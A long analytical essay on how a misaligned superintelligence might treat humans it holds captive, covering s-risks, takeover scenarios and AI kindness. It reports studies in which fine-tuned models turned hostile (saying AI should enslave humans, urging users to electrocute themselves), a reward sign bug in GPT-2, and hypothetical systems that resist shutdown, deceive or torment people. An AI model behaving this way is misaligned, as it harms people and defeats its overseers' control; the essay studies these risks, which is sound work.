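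Conditions on farms improve partly because people who care about chickens put pressure on the companies. A superintelligence in control wouldn't face that pressure, which is a strong reason not to assume that useful captives will be comfortable.

The treatment of farmed hens doesn't show that human captivity would be miserable. Farms crowd hens because they compete on price, and feed and housing make up most of the cost of an egg. A superintelligence with no competitors would save a negligible part of its resources by crowding a few thousand people. If it didn't care how they felt, it would still crowd them for that small saving if comfort did nothing for its results, but even a small improvement in the results could justify treating them well.

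### When fear spoils the data

Comfort improves the results of some animal experiments. In 2010, Jane Hurst and Rebecca West at the University of Liverpool found that mice were more anxious when picked up by the tail than when carried in a tunnel or cupped hands. In later tests, mice lifted by the tail barely explored, so they did badly at telling a new smell from a familiar one. A researcher who didn't know about the effect of handling might have concluded that the mice couldn't smell the difference.

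Stress can also hide pain. A team led by McGill University researchers reported in 2014 that mice and rats showed fewer signs of pain when the room contained a man, or just a T-shirt a man had worn. The smell caused stress, which dulled the pain. A painkiller could therefore seem more or less effective depending on who ran the experiment.

How much comfort a superintelligence would provide therefore depends on what it wanted to measure.

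| What the system wants from people | Would distress spoil it? | The least it would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour, such as friendship or trade | Yes | Something that feels like an ordinary town |
| The effects of a drug or disease | Often | A calm, clean place with little freedom |
| Tissue, genes or children | Only if it harms health or fertility | Food, medicine and confinement |
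| A reserve in case it needs humans later | Only if they die out | Whatever keeps enough of them alive |
| Reactions to fear or pain | No | Very little |

The best reasons for keeping living people were to study whole societies and to check computer models against real behaviour. Much of that work belongs in the first row, so the comfortable version of the forecast has some basis. But checking the models in extreme situations would put some people in the last row.

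The system would also have no reason to provide more comfort than the study needed. Laboratory mice that are moved in tunnels to reduce stress, for example, still live in boxes. Lying would often be a better way to keep people calm than drugs or breeding for placidity, because those could change the behaviour the system wanted to observe.

### Two kinds of hive

Beekeepers who used the old straw hives, called skeps, had a practical reason to kill their colonies. The bees fixed their combs to the inside of the skep, so the keeper couldn't take the honey without cutting up the nest. A colony that lost its honey in autumn would probably starve before spring anyway.

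Keepers commonly weighed their hives and killed the colonies in the heaviest, which had the most honey, and the lightest, which were unlikely to last the winter. They kept the colonies in between to produce the next year's swarms. A very productive colony was therefore more likely to be killed than an average one.

In 1851 the American minister Lorenzo Langstroth worked out how to stop bees gluing the parts of a hive together. Bees leave a gap open as a passage if it is a little under a centimetre wide, so he left a gap of that size around wooden frames so that keepers could lift them out. Modern keepers leave the bees enough honey for the winter or feed them sugar syrup.

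Better hives didn't end the killing everywhere. Until the 1980s, many beekeepers on the Canadian prairies gassed their colonies every autumn and bought new bees from the United States in spring, because this was cheaper than keeping the colonies alive through the winter. The practice largely ended after 1987, when Canada closed its border to American bees to keep out parasitic mites.

A superintelligence would be in the position of a skep keeper only if it had to destroy people to learn what it wanted. Detailed brain mapping still requires this kind of destruction. Scientists made the complete map of a fruit fly's brain published in 2024 from images of about 7,000 slices of one fly's brain. But a superintelligence could probably invent a scanner that mapped a living person's brain in as much detail, just as Langstroth's frames let beekeepers take honey without killing the bees.

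The Canadian example seems a closer match for a capable system. If the system could store embryos and raise new people whenever it had another question, it might kill the current population because restarting would take fewer resources than keeping everyone alive between experiments. Better technology would make restarting easier.

The hive comparison can also hide what happens to individuals. A worker bee lives for about six weeks in summer, so a colony that lasts for years replaces its members many times. A superintelligence could likewise keep a human population going for centuries while killing every person in it at 40.

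### What brings the last day

The system might end the captivity once it had answered its question, so the length would depend on the research. A drug study might take weeks, while a study of inheritance could outlast everyone who was alive when it began.

The keeping might also end because a substitute arrived, as it did for most working horses when cars came into use. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar for cattle if companies learn to make beef without them. A substitute could replace all the captives at once, and they might have no warning because it would be developed somewhere else.

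Or the system might want the resources that people were using. Its incentive to take them would probably be strongest at the beginning, when Earth was its main source of materials and a delay would slow everything that followed. People who survived the early expansion would later occupy a tiny part of what the system controlled, but it might still take that part eventually if it had no reason to keep them.

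Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 1% chance that the system answers its question, a 3% chance that it finds a substitute and a 1% chance that it wants the resources. The captivity has about a 5% chance of ending each year, so it lasts about 20 years on average. If the question had no final answer, the yearly chance would fall to 4% and the average would rise only to 25 years. Even endless curiosity about humans wouldn't protect people for long if the system could satisfy it better with something else.

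None of the three causes requires killing, except perhaps when the system wants the resources at once. The system could stop people having children and support everyone already alive until they died naturally, which would take about a century. It could also release them, but it would then have to leave them somewhere habitable and make sure they never built a rival. Either option would take very little of its resources, though more than killing them would. Someone who predicts comfort until the killing therefore needs to explain why the system would spend resources on comfort but not on either of these alternatives. The simplest explanation is that it kept people comfortable only for the sake of the data.

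### The pig's interest in bacon

A life that ends this way might still seem better than no life at all. The Victorian critic Leslie Stephen made this case for farm animals. "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon," he wrote, because without that demand there would be no pigs. The philosopher David Ritchie used the same argument for sheep and cattle, and added that farmers feed and look after them. People call the argument the logic of the larder, after the place where a household keeps its meat. The Prindle Institute (2022), which applies it to the debate over meat substitutes, says it is also called the replaceability argument.

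The vegetarian campaigner Henry Salt replied to both men. In *The Philosopher and the Pig*, Salt (1896) imagines a pig answering Stephen. The pig says that nobody asked whether it wanted to be born, and that it never agreed to be butchered in exchange for its life. It suspects that Stephen decided to eat pork first and looked for a moral reason afterwards. It also points out that its housing is filthy.

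Salt mainly objected that the argument brings another existence into a question about this one. Before birth, there is no pig that could benefit from being born or bargain over it. He repeated the point in *A Metaphysic of the Larder*, a reply to the clergyman William Inge, where he called any comparison between existing and not existing false reasoning.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan accepts part of Salt's objection but thinks the larder argument still has some force. In *Eating animals the nice way*, McMahan (2008) considers farmers who give animals contented lives and then kill them painlessly. He agrees that existing can't be better for an animal than never existing, since if it had never existed, there would be no animal for whom that was worse. But a life can be good or bad in itself, depending on whether the good in it outweighs the bad. The farming as a whole can therefore be good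 for the animals, even though the killing is bad for them.

McMahan still thinks the killing is usually wrong. By the time of the killing, the animal exists and has an interest in the years ahead of it, while its death would give twenty people a few minutes each of slightly more enjoyable food. The farmer can't justify the killing by saying he gave the animal its life, because the same reasoning would let parents kill their children.

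One reply is that we should judge the farming as a whole, including the good lives it creates. But a good policy doesn't make every act within it acceptable. McMahan compares the farming to threatening nuclear retaliation. Even if the threat was justified because it might prevent an attack, carrying it out after an attack would kill millions of people for no purpose.

McMahan also considers a human version, in which a society with strict limits on births allows some extra people to be born on condition that it painlessly kills them at 50 and uses their organs to save others. Their lives would be well worth living, and they would never have existed otherwise. He thinks this is clearly wrong because people have a right not to be killed, whatever the reason for their birth.

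The larder argument is also much weaker for people. Its defenders say that an animal loses comparatively little by dying early and is only weakly connected to its future self. Neither is true of a woman with a half-finished book and a daughter starting school.

McMahan objects to what the keeper does. That objection doesn't imply that the captives' lives would be bad, and the captives might be glad to have lived. Someone judging the forecast has to assess the wrong done to them separately from the quality of their lives.

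### Forty good years and one terrible day

Suppose an ordinary good day adds 1 point to a life and a terrible day subtracts 1,000. Forty good years contain about 14,610 good days. One terrible day at the end lowers the total to about 13,610, so the life is still well worth living. That last day would have to be more than 14 times as bad to cancel out the rest.

An ordinary life of 80 good years would total 29,220 points, so the captive has lost 15,610. Only 1,000 of those come from the terrible day, and the other 14,610 come from the 40 missing years. People who talk about "one bad day" are therefore counting about 6% of the loss. Even if the killing is painless, the captive still loses the 14,610 points from the missing years.

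The total is lower if the captive knows they will be killed. Suppose that knowledge removes 30% of the value of every day after they learn of it.

| Life | Total |
|---|---|
| 80 ordinary years | 29,220 |
| 40 good years and a terrible last day, with no warning | 13,610 |
| The same life, but the person finds out at 30 | 12,514 |
| The same life, but the person finds out at 10 | 10,323 |

Someone who finds out at 30 loses slightly more from knowing than from the terrible day, and someone who finds out at 10 loses more than three times as much from knowing as from that day.

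The 30% figure is invented, and the evidence from people in comparable situations is mixed. A Canadian study published in 1992 followed people who took a test for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that is eventually fatal. Those who learned they were at increased risk were no more distressed on average during the following year than before the test. But they had chosen to take the test, which most people at risk of the disease decline.

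Uncertainty about the date might be harder to bear. Japan tells condemned prisoners of their execution only on the day itself. The government says earlier notice could disturb their peace of mind. Two prisoners who sued in 2021 called the practice inhumane because prisoners can wake up every morning not knowing whether it is their last. Captives who knew the system would kill them when its research ended, but didn't know when it would end, would be in much the same position.

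People born in captivity might not know that anything was wrong. If the system killed everyone at 40, they would never meet anyone older and might think 40 was the natural length of a life. They would still lose the next 40 years. The loss would disappear only if they couldn't have lived longer, for instance because the system had bred them to die at 40. McMahan also considers a case like this, in which people's genes kill them at 50 so that others can use their organs. He thinks it would still be wrong to create them, but admits he can't say exactly why.

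## Judging the severe case: suffering as a by-product and as an aim

A system that keeps people comfortable only to get good data has no reason to do so when the data doesn't depend on their comfort. A woman in its study of untreated burns could suffer terribly even though the system had no interest in her suffering. If it wanted her to suffer, the first hour might feel the same to her, but no result would end her ordeal.

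*Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how AI could lead to suffering on a vast scale. In it, DiGiovanni calls suffering incidental when it is a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and agential when someone causes it on purpose. How bad the outcome could get depends largely on which kind of suffering is involved.

| | Suffering as a by-product | Suffering as the aim |
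|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | As many as the purpose needs | As many as the system can manage |
| Duration | Until it stops being useful | As long as the system can keep them alive |
| Effect of better technology | Often less suffering | More suffering |
| A victim's death | Matters only if a replacement is hard to find | A loss, so the system prevents it |

In the earlier examples, the patients in the ward suffer as a by-product of a study, while the people in the cells suffer because the system aims to make them suffer. The cells involve about 17 million times as much severe suffering.

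Neglect could last as long as the system kept people, and it might end only if a gentler method happened to be easier. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses Ben West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", so factory farming might end once growing meat from cells takes less effort than raising animals.

The easiest course for a superintelligence could also be one that causes suffering. Sotala and Gloor describe a superintelligence that builds vast numbers of lesser minds to do its work, and makes them capable of pain because pain is the simplest way to control them. Pain may have evolved for a similar reason. Sotala and Gloor draw on a theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and the building of skills. A system that needed obedient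 workers might therefore make them able to feel fear but not joy.

That suffering would be useful for as long as there was work to do, so suffering as a by-product could reach the scale of an s-risk, though the victims wouldn't be human. For people in a laboratory, by-product suffering is mostly limited by how much there is to learn from hurting them.

### A small target

The usual argument against expecting deliberate torment is that hardly any goals lead to it. Most goals a system could have, such as making paperclips or solving equations, have nothing to do with people. Suffering also requires a mind in a particular state, and very few arrangements of matter are minds. A system whose goals were far from human values would probably leave a universe with no suffering in it, unless suffering helped it achieve something else. DiGiovanni accepts much of this, and adds that there is no direct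 evidence for s-risks and that most intelligent agents would rather do other things with the future.

Some people try to quantify the argument with a rule that halves a goal's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If describing human minds in torment takes 200 more bits than describing paperclips, torment is about 10⁶⁰ times less likely as a goal under this rule.

But the calculation treats the system's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. Real developers train their systems on human writing, ask people to rate the results, and reward the systems for helping users. When this goes wrong, the system usually learns something related to the target, such as flattering the people who rate it. A system trained on millions of descriptions of pain also has a concept of suffering, so its goal could refer to that concept without describing a mind from scratch. If that reference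 took only ten extra bits, torment would be about 1,000 times less likely than paperclips under the same rule.

That reply is incomplete too, because a goal related to people doesn't have to involve living people. In Yudkowsky's example, a system that learned to value smiles might fill the solar system with microscopic smiling faces, which would feel nothing. Human training data makes torment more likely than it would be if goals were drawn at random, but nobody knows how to calculate how much more.

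### A goal with the sign reversed

A system designed to prevent suffering could end up causing it deliberately if a sign error reversed its objective. OpenAI made a similar error in 2019 while training its language model GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly. The forum discussion *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* begins with OpenAI's description of the error.

A change to the code reversed the reward, so the model learned to write whatever people would rate worst. A reversed reward usually produces gibberish, but the same bug also changed the sign of a term that governs how natural the text is, and the model kept writing fluently. OpenAI had told its raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

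A reversed goal leads to torment only if the original goal treated some outcomes as worse than an empty universe.

| What the system counts | What it wants | What it wants if the sign flips |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | As many paperclips as possible | No paperclips |
| Happy people | As many happy people as possible | No happy people, which killing everyone achieves |
| Happy people minus suffering people | Many happy people and no suffering | As many suffering people as possible |

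Sotala and Gloor describe a safeguard based on this, which Yudkowsky proposed. Developers would never try to give a system a complete account of human values, so a reversed goal couldn't direct it towards anything worse than death. A crude example would be a system whose goal only counted happy people. The safeguard has become harder to apply, because a system that learns from human writing will know what people dread, even if its developers don't intend it to. Developers would have to keep that knowledge out of its goal.

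For this route to end in torment, the developers must combine skill and carelessness in an odd way: they must describe human values almost perfectly, get the sign wrong, and fail to notice while they can still switch the system off. One participant in the forum discussion had made this sign error many times and found that the system usually failed to learn. Another objection is that a system with a reversed goal would behave badly from the start of training, before it had learned to deceive anyone.

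The OpenAI bug lasted for a whole training run, but GPT-2 could do nothing worse in that time than write obscene text. The mistake would be more dangerous if developers gave a goal to a system that was already highly capable, or if the sign changed after release. Developers today train a model on text first and shape its behaviour afterwards, which is closer to the first case than starting with a system that knows nothing.

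### Near misses and the dartboard

A goal can also be terrible without a reversed sign if it is a near miss, meaning that it comes close to human values but is wrong in a way that produces suffering. Suppose a system learns from people that life is precious and concludes that it must prevent death whatever the consequences. When a man with a painful, incurable disease asks to die, it keeps him alive for 300 years.

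Sotala and Gloor give a historical example of how a system might acquire such a value. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthesia during childbirth because they thought it could cause "improper" dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. A system that learned its values from the historical record might give ideas like this more weight than anybody does now. DiGiovanni adds the case of a system that cares about conscious minds but has a mistaken idea of happiness, and fills the universe with suffering minds.

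Brian Tomasik, a longtime writer on suffering risks, argues that an AI with slightly wrong goals might cause more suffering than one whose goals are unrelated to ours. People on AI forums sometimes explain the idea with a dartboard. The bullseye is a future people would be glad of. Some other parts of the board are horrific futures, in which the system's goals concern minds but are wrong about what should happen to them. Missing the board means a universe of paperclips, which is as bad as extinction but no worse.

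The following numbers are invented.

| Developers' aim | Misses the board | Hits a horrific part | Hits a good part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 95% | 1% | 4% |
| Fair | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Good | 5% | 2% | 93% |

Improving developers' aim from poor to fair makes a horrific outcome five times as likely. Improving it from fair to good lowers the chance, but it is still twice what it was with poor aim. Good aim also makes a good future far more likely, so almost everyone would want developers to improve. Someone who cares only about avoiding torment might prefer developers with poor aim.

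Whether alignment research helps depends partly on what developers would build without more of it. If they would build an AI whose goals have nothing to do with people, a little progress could be dangerous, because it could produce goals that involve people but are badly wrong. If training on human material means the AI's goals will involve people anyway, better alignment mostly makes the horrific outcomes less likely. Sotala and Gloor recommend alignment research because hardly anyone wants a future full of suffering. DiGiovanni doubts that it reliably reduces s-risks, since it might also produce near misses, give cruel people control of a powerful system, or lead to a future with many more minds and little concern for the unhappy ones.

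Avoiding pain is one of the most widely shared human values, so even a rough copy of our values ought to include it. A system with values close to ours might also let people correct it. Those are good reasons to expect most such systems to have milder flaws, but those reasons are weaker if a system is wrong about what suffering is or values something else more than avoiding it.

### Spite

Spite is wanting others to be worse off, even at some loss to yourself. DiGiovanni describes two ways that training might produce it in an AI. The system could imitate vengeful behaviour in human data, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to in 2023 when it turned hostile towards some users, or training could favour spiteful systems because they win.

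Suppose a system can give up 1 point to destroy 3 of a rival's. If it has only one rival and the developers keep whichever system scores higher, this spiteful move gives it a 2-point lead. If it has ten rivals, the move lowers their average score by only 0.3, so the system falls 0.7 behind that average. Competition therefore rewards this kind of spite mainly when there are few competitors and only relative scores matter.

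Developers can avoid much of this risk of spite by rewarding systems for their own results rather than for beating rivals. A system that still became spiteful would have learned to beat rivals in training, so it might lose interest in humans once they could no longer compete with it. Killing people would also frustrate nearly everything they want, so a spiteful system might kill them rather than keep them alive to suffer.

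Revenge is more worrying because it can continue after the victim has lost. DiGiovanni notes that many people, throughout history, have felt that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than is needed to deter or reform them. Human writing contains detailed and sometimes approving descriptions of eternal punishment, and a system that had absorbed that idea could treat attempts to switch it off as crimes. But the same writing contains far more ordinary decency, and most punishments people imagine eventually end. A system would have to learn an extreme version of revenge and then keep it as a lasting goal.

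### When training on bad code made chatbots hostile

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of narrow training could make a chatbot hostile in general. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, and trained it further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code that never mentioned the security flaws. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code and used another model to score the replies.

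About 20% of the coherent replies were misaligned. When asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, the model sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions other replies that told users to electrocute themselves or called for humanity's eradication. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

The apparent purpose of the training mattered. Training on the same insecure code didn't make the model hostile when the users in the examples said they needed it for a security class. This suggests the original training had taught the model something about what sort of assistant would secretly give people dangerous code.

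*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared two training methods on the same 6,000 examples. One changed every part of the model. The other, low-rank training, used less computing power and adjusted a small add-on while leaving the original model unchanged. Only low-rank training had much effect.

| Researchers | Model trained on insecure code | Misaligned replies |
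|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | About 50% |
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | About 20% |
| Betley and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.7% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B, low-rank training | 3.4% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B, full training | 0.3% |
| Domingues and colleagues | Average of eight other open models | Under 0.5% |

Betley's team excluded incoherent replies from the total, while Drake and Eberstadt included them, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But they still differ far too much for anyone to treat 20% as a property of AI in general.

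Domingues and colleagues also tried twelve other training sets, including bad financial advice, and tested eight kinds of misbehaviour separately with more than 3,000 test items. They measured each change as a share of the largest increase possible for that model. On this measure, hostility to humans rose by an average of 46% in Ministral-3-14B, the worst affected model. A rise of that size would take a model from hostile replies to 10% of the prompts to hostile replies to about half. In the two newest models, hostility rose by 7% (Gemma-4-31B) and not at all (Qwen3.8-27B). Qwen may have stayed the same only because the training method reached too little of the model.

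Researchers disagree about the cause. Drake and Eberstadt found a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a hostile character. Adding it to a related model that hadn't had the harmful training raised misaligned replies to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for a random pattern. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that the hostile character is already in the model before the harmful training. In one experiment it describes, suppressing such a pattern throughout training cut misaligned replies from 4.75% to 1.6%, while suppressing a random one barely helped.

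*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that the new training wears away the model's earlier safety training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) asks whether the effect is emergent, given how the original model represents the harmful examples.

The hostile character also depends on details of training, and a safeguard that works for one kind of training can make another kind worse. Drake and Eberstadt could remove the effect of insecure code with inoculation, adding an instruction to produce the bad behaviour to the training examples so that the model was less likely to infer a bad character from them. But when they trained a model on bad medical advice and steered it away from the hostile pattern as it learned, misaligned replies roughly doubled, from 24% to about 50%.

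These experiments support the claim that AI goals aren't random. A model trained on human writing seems able to adopt a hostile character easily, and developers can bring that character out without meaning to. A paperclip-like goal has no similar ready-made character for a model to adopt.

These results are much weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would want. A model can learn to write like a villain from fiction, which contains many villainous machines. Even GPT-4o gave acceptable answers about four times in five, which is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to harm people, unless it was hiding that wish most of the time. Enslaving or eradicating people is also different from tormenting them, because slaves have to be fit for work and dead people can't suffer.

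Better evidence would be a system that sought out ways to cause suffering across many situations, gave up another goal to do so, and kept doing it after further training. The eight questions don't test for any of that.

### Cruel people and obedient machines

The remaining route does not require a mistake in the system's goals. Developers could succeed in making a superintelligence obey orders, and someone cruel could then control it.

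DiGiovanni points out that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation. People who enjoy causing pain may therefore be unusually likely to seek power and unusually good at getting it. A sadistic ruler with a superintelligence would not be limited, as past tyrants were, by old age and the need for loyal guards. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a regime could keep criminals alive indefinitely to punish them, or heal its victims to hurt them again.

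They also describe a less obvious version, in which the first superintelligence gives everyone alive their own planet or galaxy, with no rules about what they do there. If one person in 100,000 used theirs for torture, there would be 80,000 such places. Sharing out power this way prevents a single tyrant but doesn't protect anyone created inside a cruel person's territory.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) warns that bad actors could use the effect to misalign a model broadly, although it notes that other researchers have found quick ways to realign affected models. A tyrant wouldn't need to do this if the system already obeyed, but someone who stole a well-behaved system might.

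Few people want suffering for its own sake, and most of those who do will never control a leading AI company or a government. A ruler with a superintelligence could also give nearly everyone a good life with little sacrifice, so even a sadist might torment a few enemies and leave everyone else alone. That would be monstrous for the victims but far smaller in scale than an s-risk. Still, cruelty by a human ruler has much more precedent than the other routes, because many rulers have tortured people and no machine has had that aim.

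Conflict between superintelligences could add another danger, because one might torment people, or threaten to, in order to extract concessions from a rival that cared about them.

### What one chance in 30,000 would mean

Published estimates of these risks are rare and don't always cover the same thing. Sotala and Gloor describe s-risks as comparable to extinction in both severity and probability, while DiGiovanni says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. The estimates differ partly because Sotala and Gloor count many kinds of suffering that nobody intends, whereas DiGiovanni is talking about the most extreme outcomes.

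In the discussion of OpenAI's bug, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of catastrophe from a reversed goal at about 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. Kokotajlo hadn't settled on an estimate beforehand, but thought in retrospect that it would have been about 1 in 3,000. Kokotajlo cut that to a tenth after another participant argued that developers would simply switch the system off, as OpenAI had.

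That participant put the chance at under one in a million for a system that starts with no knowledge, and went no lower only because of a general wariness of tiny probabilities. As someone else in the discussion pointed out, this is a poor reason to act on the number. Kokotajlo argued more concretely that the mistake had already happened once, at a major company, and that greater care in future might only make it ten times less likely.

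To see what such a figure would imply, suppose that the chance of extinction from AI is 1 in 2. That is an illustration, not an estimate. A reversed goal would carry the same weight in a decision if its outcome were worse than extinction by a factor of

(1/2) ÷ (1/30,000) = 15,000

Kokotajlo's own range gives anything from 1,500 to 150,000.

In the earlier example of captive lives, an ordinary good day added 1 point and a terrible day subtracted 1,000. On that scale, someone who dies with 40 good years ahead loses 14,610 points. An outcome 15,000 times as bad is a loss of about 219 million points, equal to 600 years of terrible days.

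| Chance of a reversed goal | How many times worse than extinction it must be | Terrible years per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 1,500 | 60 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 15,000 | 600 |
| 1 in 300,000 | 150,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 20,000 |

A system whose goal was suffering and that could keep people alive indefinitely might well torment them for more than 600 years, or torment more people than are alive today. So a small probability isn't enough by itself to dismiss the risk.

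The inputs are very weak, though. Kokotajlo's figure is a remembered impression that changed by a factor of ten after one reply, and the range around it is also a guess. The value of a terrible day is invented, and people who think no amount of happiness can make up for torture would reject the points altogether. The comparison also counts only people alive now. Someone who thinks extinction is bad mainly because it prevents future generations would need the torment to be far worse before judging it as bad as extinction.

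The 1 in 30,000 figure also covers only a reversed goal. Near misses, spite and cruel rulers would all add to the chance of torment, but we can't tell from this figure by how much.

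## Judging whether people could end up better off

Torment is the worst outcome anyone forecasts, but some people who take an AI takeover seriously think humanity could do fairly well. The AI might care about us slightly, prefer a settlement to a war, or expect someone far away to reward it for sparing us. To judge any of these hopes, you need to know who would provide the benefit, why, and whether they would keep providing it once people were no longer useful.

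Whether people end up better off also depends on what their lives are compared with. Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die in a takeover. Suppose the survivors live well afterwards, and that without the system everyone would have had another 40 ordinary years on average. Any good year leaves the survivors better off than if they had died, but each would need 80 good years to bring the average across everyone, including the dead, back to 40. If living at the system's mercy made each year worth a fifth less, they would need 100. A superintelligence might well be able to extend lives that far, but this would not make up for the loss to the people who died.

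### A little kindness and a great fortune

The most common hopeful argument is that a superintelligence with vast resources might support everyone well even if it cared about people only a little, because keeping Earth habitable would take perhaps a billionth of what it had.

Christiano makes a detailed case that such concern is likely. He defines kindness as caring at least slightly about whether existing weaker beings get what they want, and measures it by the share of resources someone would spend on them. He thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth. Anyone who is sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth is therefore predicting that it would be at least a million times less kind than humanity, the only example we have.

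Christiano argues that the question of whether an AI would be kind doesn't depend on human peculiarities, because any species about to build a powerful AI would ask it. He is responding to the objection that we ask about kindness only because humans happen to have it, as we might ask whether aliens like ice cream.

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, lived mostly among allies, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. An AI would have a different history. But Christiano thinks a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds would have their own causes for being kind. AI developers already train their systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for treating users well.

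Christiano finds one counterargument more persuasive. Evolution mostly shaped humans before they were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. That training could gradually remove kindness if kind behaviour scored worse, though he doubts that it usually would score worse.

Greenblatt puts the chance that a system would be slightly kind at about 50% or a little higher. He puts the chance that it would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%, but this also includes trade as a motive, which he considers somewhat more important than kindness. These are guesses based on a single example of a kind species, which is also too little evidence to be confident that a system would have no kindness.

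### What a billionth of its concern would buy

As the choice between an extra galaxy and a living humanity showed, caring slightly about people doesn't always mean setting aside a slight share of resources for them. Suppose a system wants paperclips and also gives a small weight, w, to people's welfare. It spends a share h of its resources on people and the rest on paperclips. Here are two ways it might value the result:

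| What the system maximises | Share it spends on people |
|---|---|
| (1 − w)(1 − h) + wh | Nothing, if w is below one half |
| (1 − w) ln(1 − h) + w ln h | Exactly w |

The first system values its trillionth paperclip as much as its first. It always gains more by turning resources into paperclips than by using them to help people, so people get nothing, however many resources it has. In the second formula, the natural logarithm (ln) rises more and more slowly, so each extra paperclip matters less than the one before. With a weight of one billionth, the second system uses a billionth of its resources for people, which is enough for everyone to live comfortably.

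The hopeful argument therefore needs a system of the second kind, or one that refuses to harm existing people for a small gain. Greenblatt says this is what he means by caring slightly. He points out that even most people who try to maximise total welfare wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. One critic replied that this is truer of humans than of systems trained to maximise a reward.

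Today's chatbots seem to have a mixture of dispositions, which favours Greenblatt's view. But a more capable system might revise its goals and let its strongest preference override the others, which one commenter gave an even chance of happening.

### Caring about a different version of us

A system that set aside resources for humanity might also want to change people in ways it considered improvements. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human attitudes to nature. Many people want to preserve wildlife, but if they could, they would probably remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive.

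Yudkowsky and Soares also give examples of the many ways a system could interpret a wish for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. None of these examples is meant as a prediction.

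Christiano thinks a system would not have to care about people as precisely as some claim. He argues that someone trying to help a weaker species would notice if its members hated the help, and would try something else. Another participant in the discussion added that a helper worried about doing harm could leave the species alone.

Soares replied that people might agree to every change and still end up in a state they would have refused at the start. Suppose a system offers a grieving woman a drug that ends her grief. Later she accepts another that ends her boredom, and then one that removes any wish to be elsewhere. She has consented each time, but by the end she would be content with anything. The exchange with Christiano made Soares somewhat more willing to believe that a misaligned system would warp people instead of killing them. Greenblatt counts changes that drastic as death if people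 haven't given informed consent.

A system with a weak wish to leave people alone would probably have other weak wishes about them, perhaps that everyone obey the law. It could devote a billionth of its resources to each wish, but it couldn't leave the same people alone and make them perfectly obedient. Putting people in shelters would solve only the conflicts over land.

General benevolence could be dangerous for a similar reason. A system that cared about all minds might prefer to replace us with happier, more intelligent beings. It might consider the harm to us as little as people building a dam usually consider the harm to squirrels in the valley. A narrower attachment to the people who already exist would protect them better.

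Soares describes a much better possibility in *Niceness is unnatural*, though he doesn't expect it. If it proved fairly easy to give an AI the kind of caring that humans have for each other, the AI might not share our taste in art or humour, but it could still help us reach the stars and leave us a large part of them. Most people would probably prefer that to a world without the system.

### What ants could ask of us

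Even a system that did what people wanted might fail to do most of the good it could. Conitzer illustrates this with seven short memoirs by imaginary humans who serve ants. He assumes that the ants have somehow made humans act on the ants' wishes, as the ants understand them.

| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Disease destroys colonies, and the humans never learn why |
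| Whatever gives them the most satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies so that they can spear them |
| Familiar tasks, with free time for study | They identify a deadly fungus but do nothing about it |
| Give information, but never act | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Take only actions that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal |
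| Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, who never learn what a planet is |
| Whatever ants would want if they understood everything humans do | A council of humans guesses, and its members disagree |

The ants can ask only for things they can think of. If they let humans go beyond that, they can no longer check what the humans are doing. Conitzer expects people to have the same problem with a superintelligence, which would have options that no human had thought of.

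This argument is about how much people could gain. The anteater farm is the only one of the seven arrangements that Conitzer says the ants would consider worse than having no humans at all. In most of the others, the ants get bridges, warnings or protection that they would otherwise lack. The fungus might have killed them anyway. Conitzer accepts that people might settle for a limited arrangement of this kind, as long as they admit what they are giving up.

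The comparison may also overstate how helpless people would be. Humans can understand explanations, and if a superintelligence were only modestly smarter than us, we could contribute to its decisions with enough effort. Conitzer sees little reason to expect such a small gap.

### Settling instead of fighting

People might still be able to bargain with a superintelligence even if they couldn't count on its kindness. Barnett expects human wages to collapse eventually, but he is more hopeful about negotiation. War destroys things that both sides want, so a misaligned system and humanity could each do better by agreeing on how to divide them than by fighting.

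Rational opponents usually go to war because they misjudge each other's strength, can't trust each other's promises, or want something they can't divide. Barnett sees no good reason to expect these problems between humans and AI. He puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, assuming that AI transforms the economy this century.

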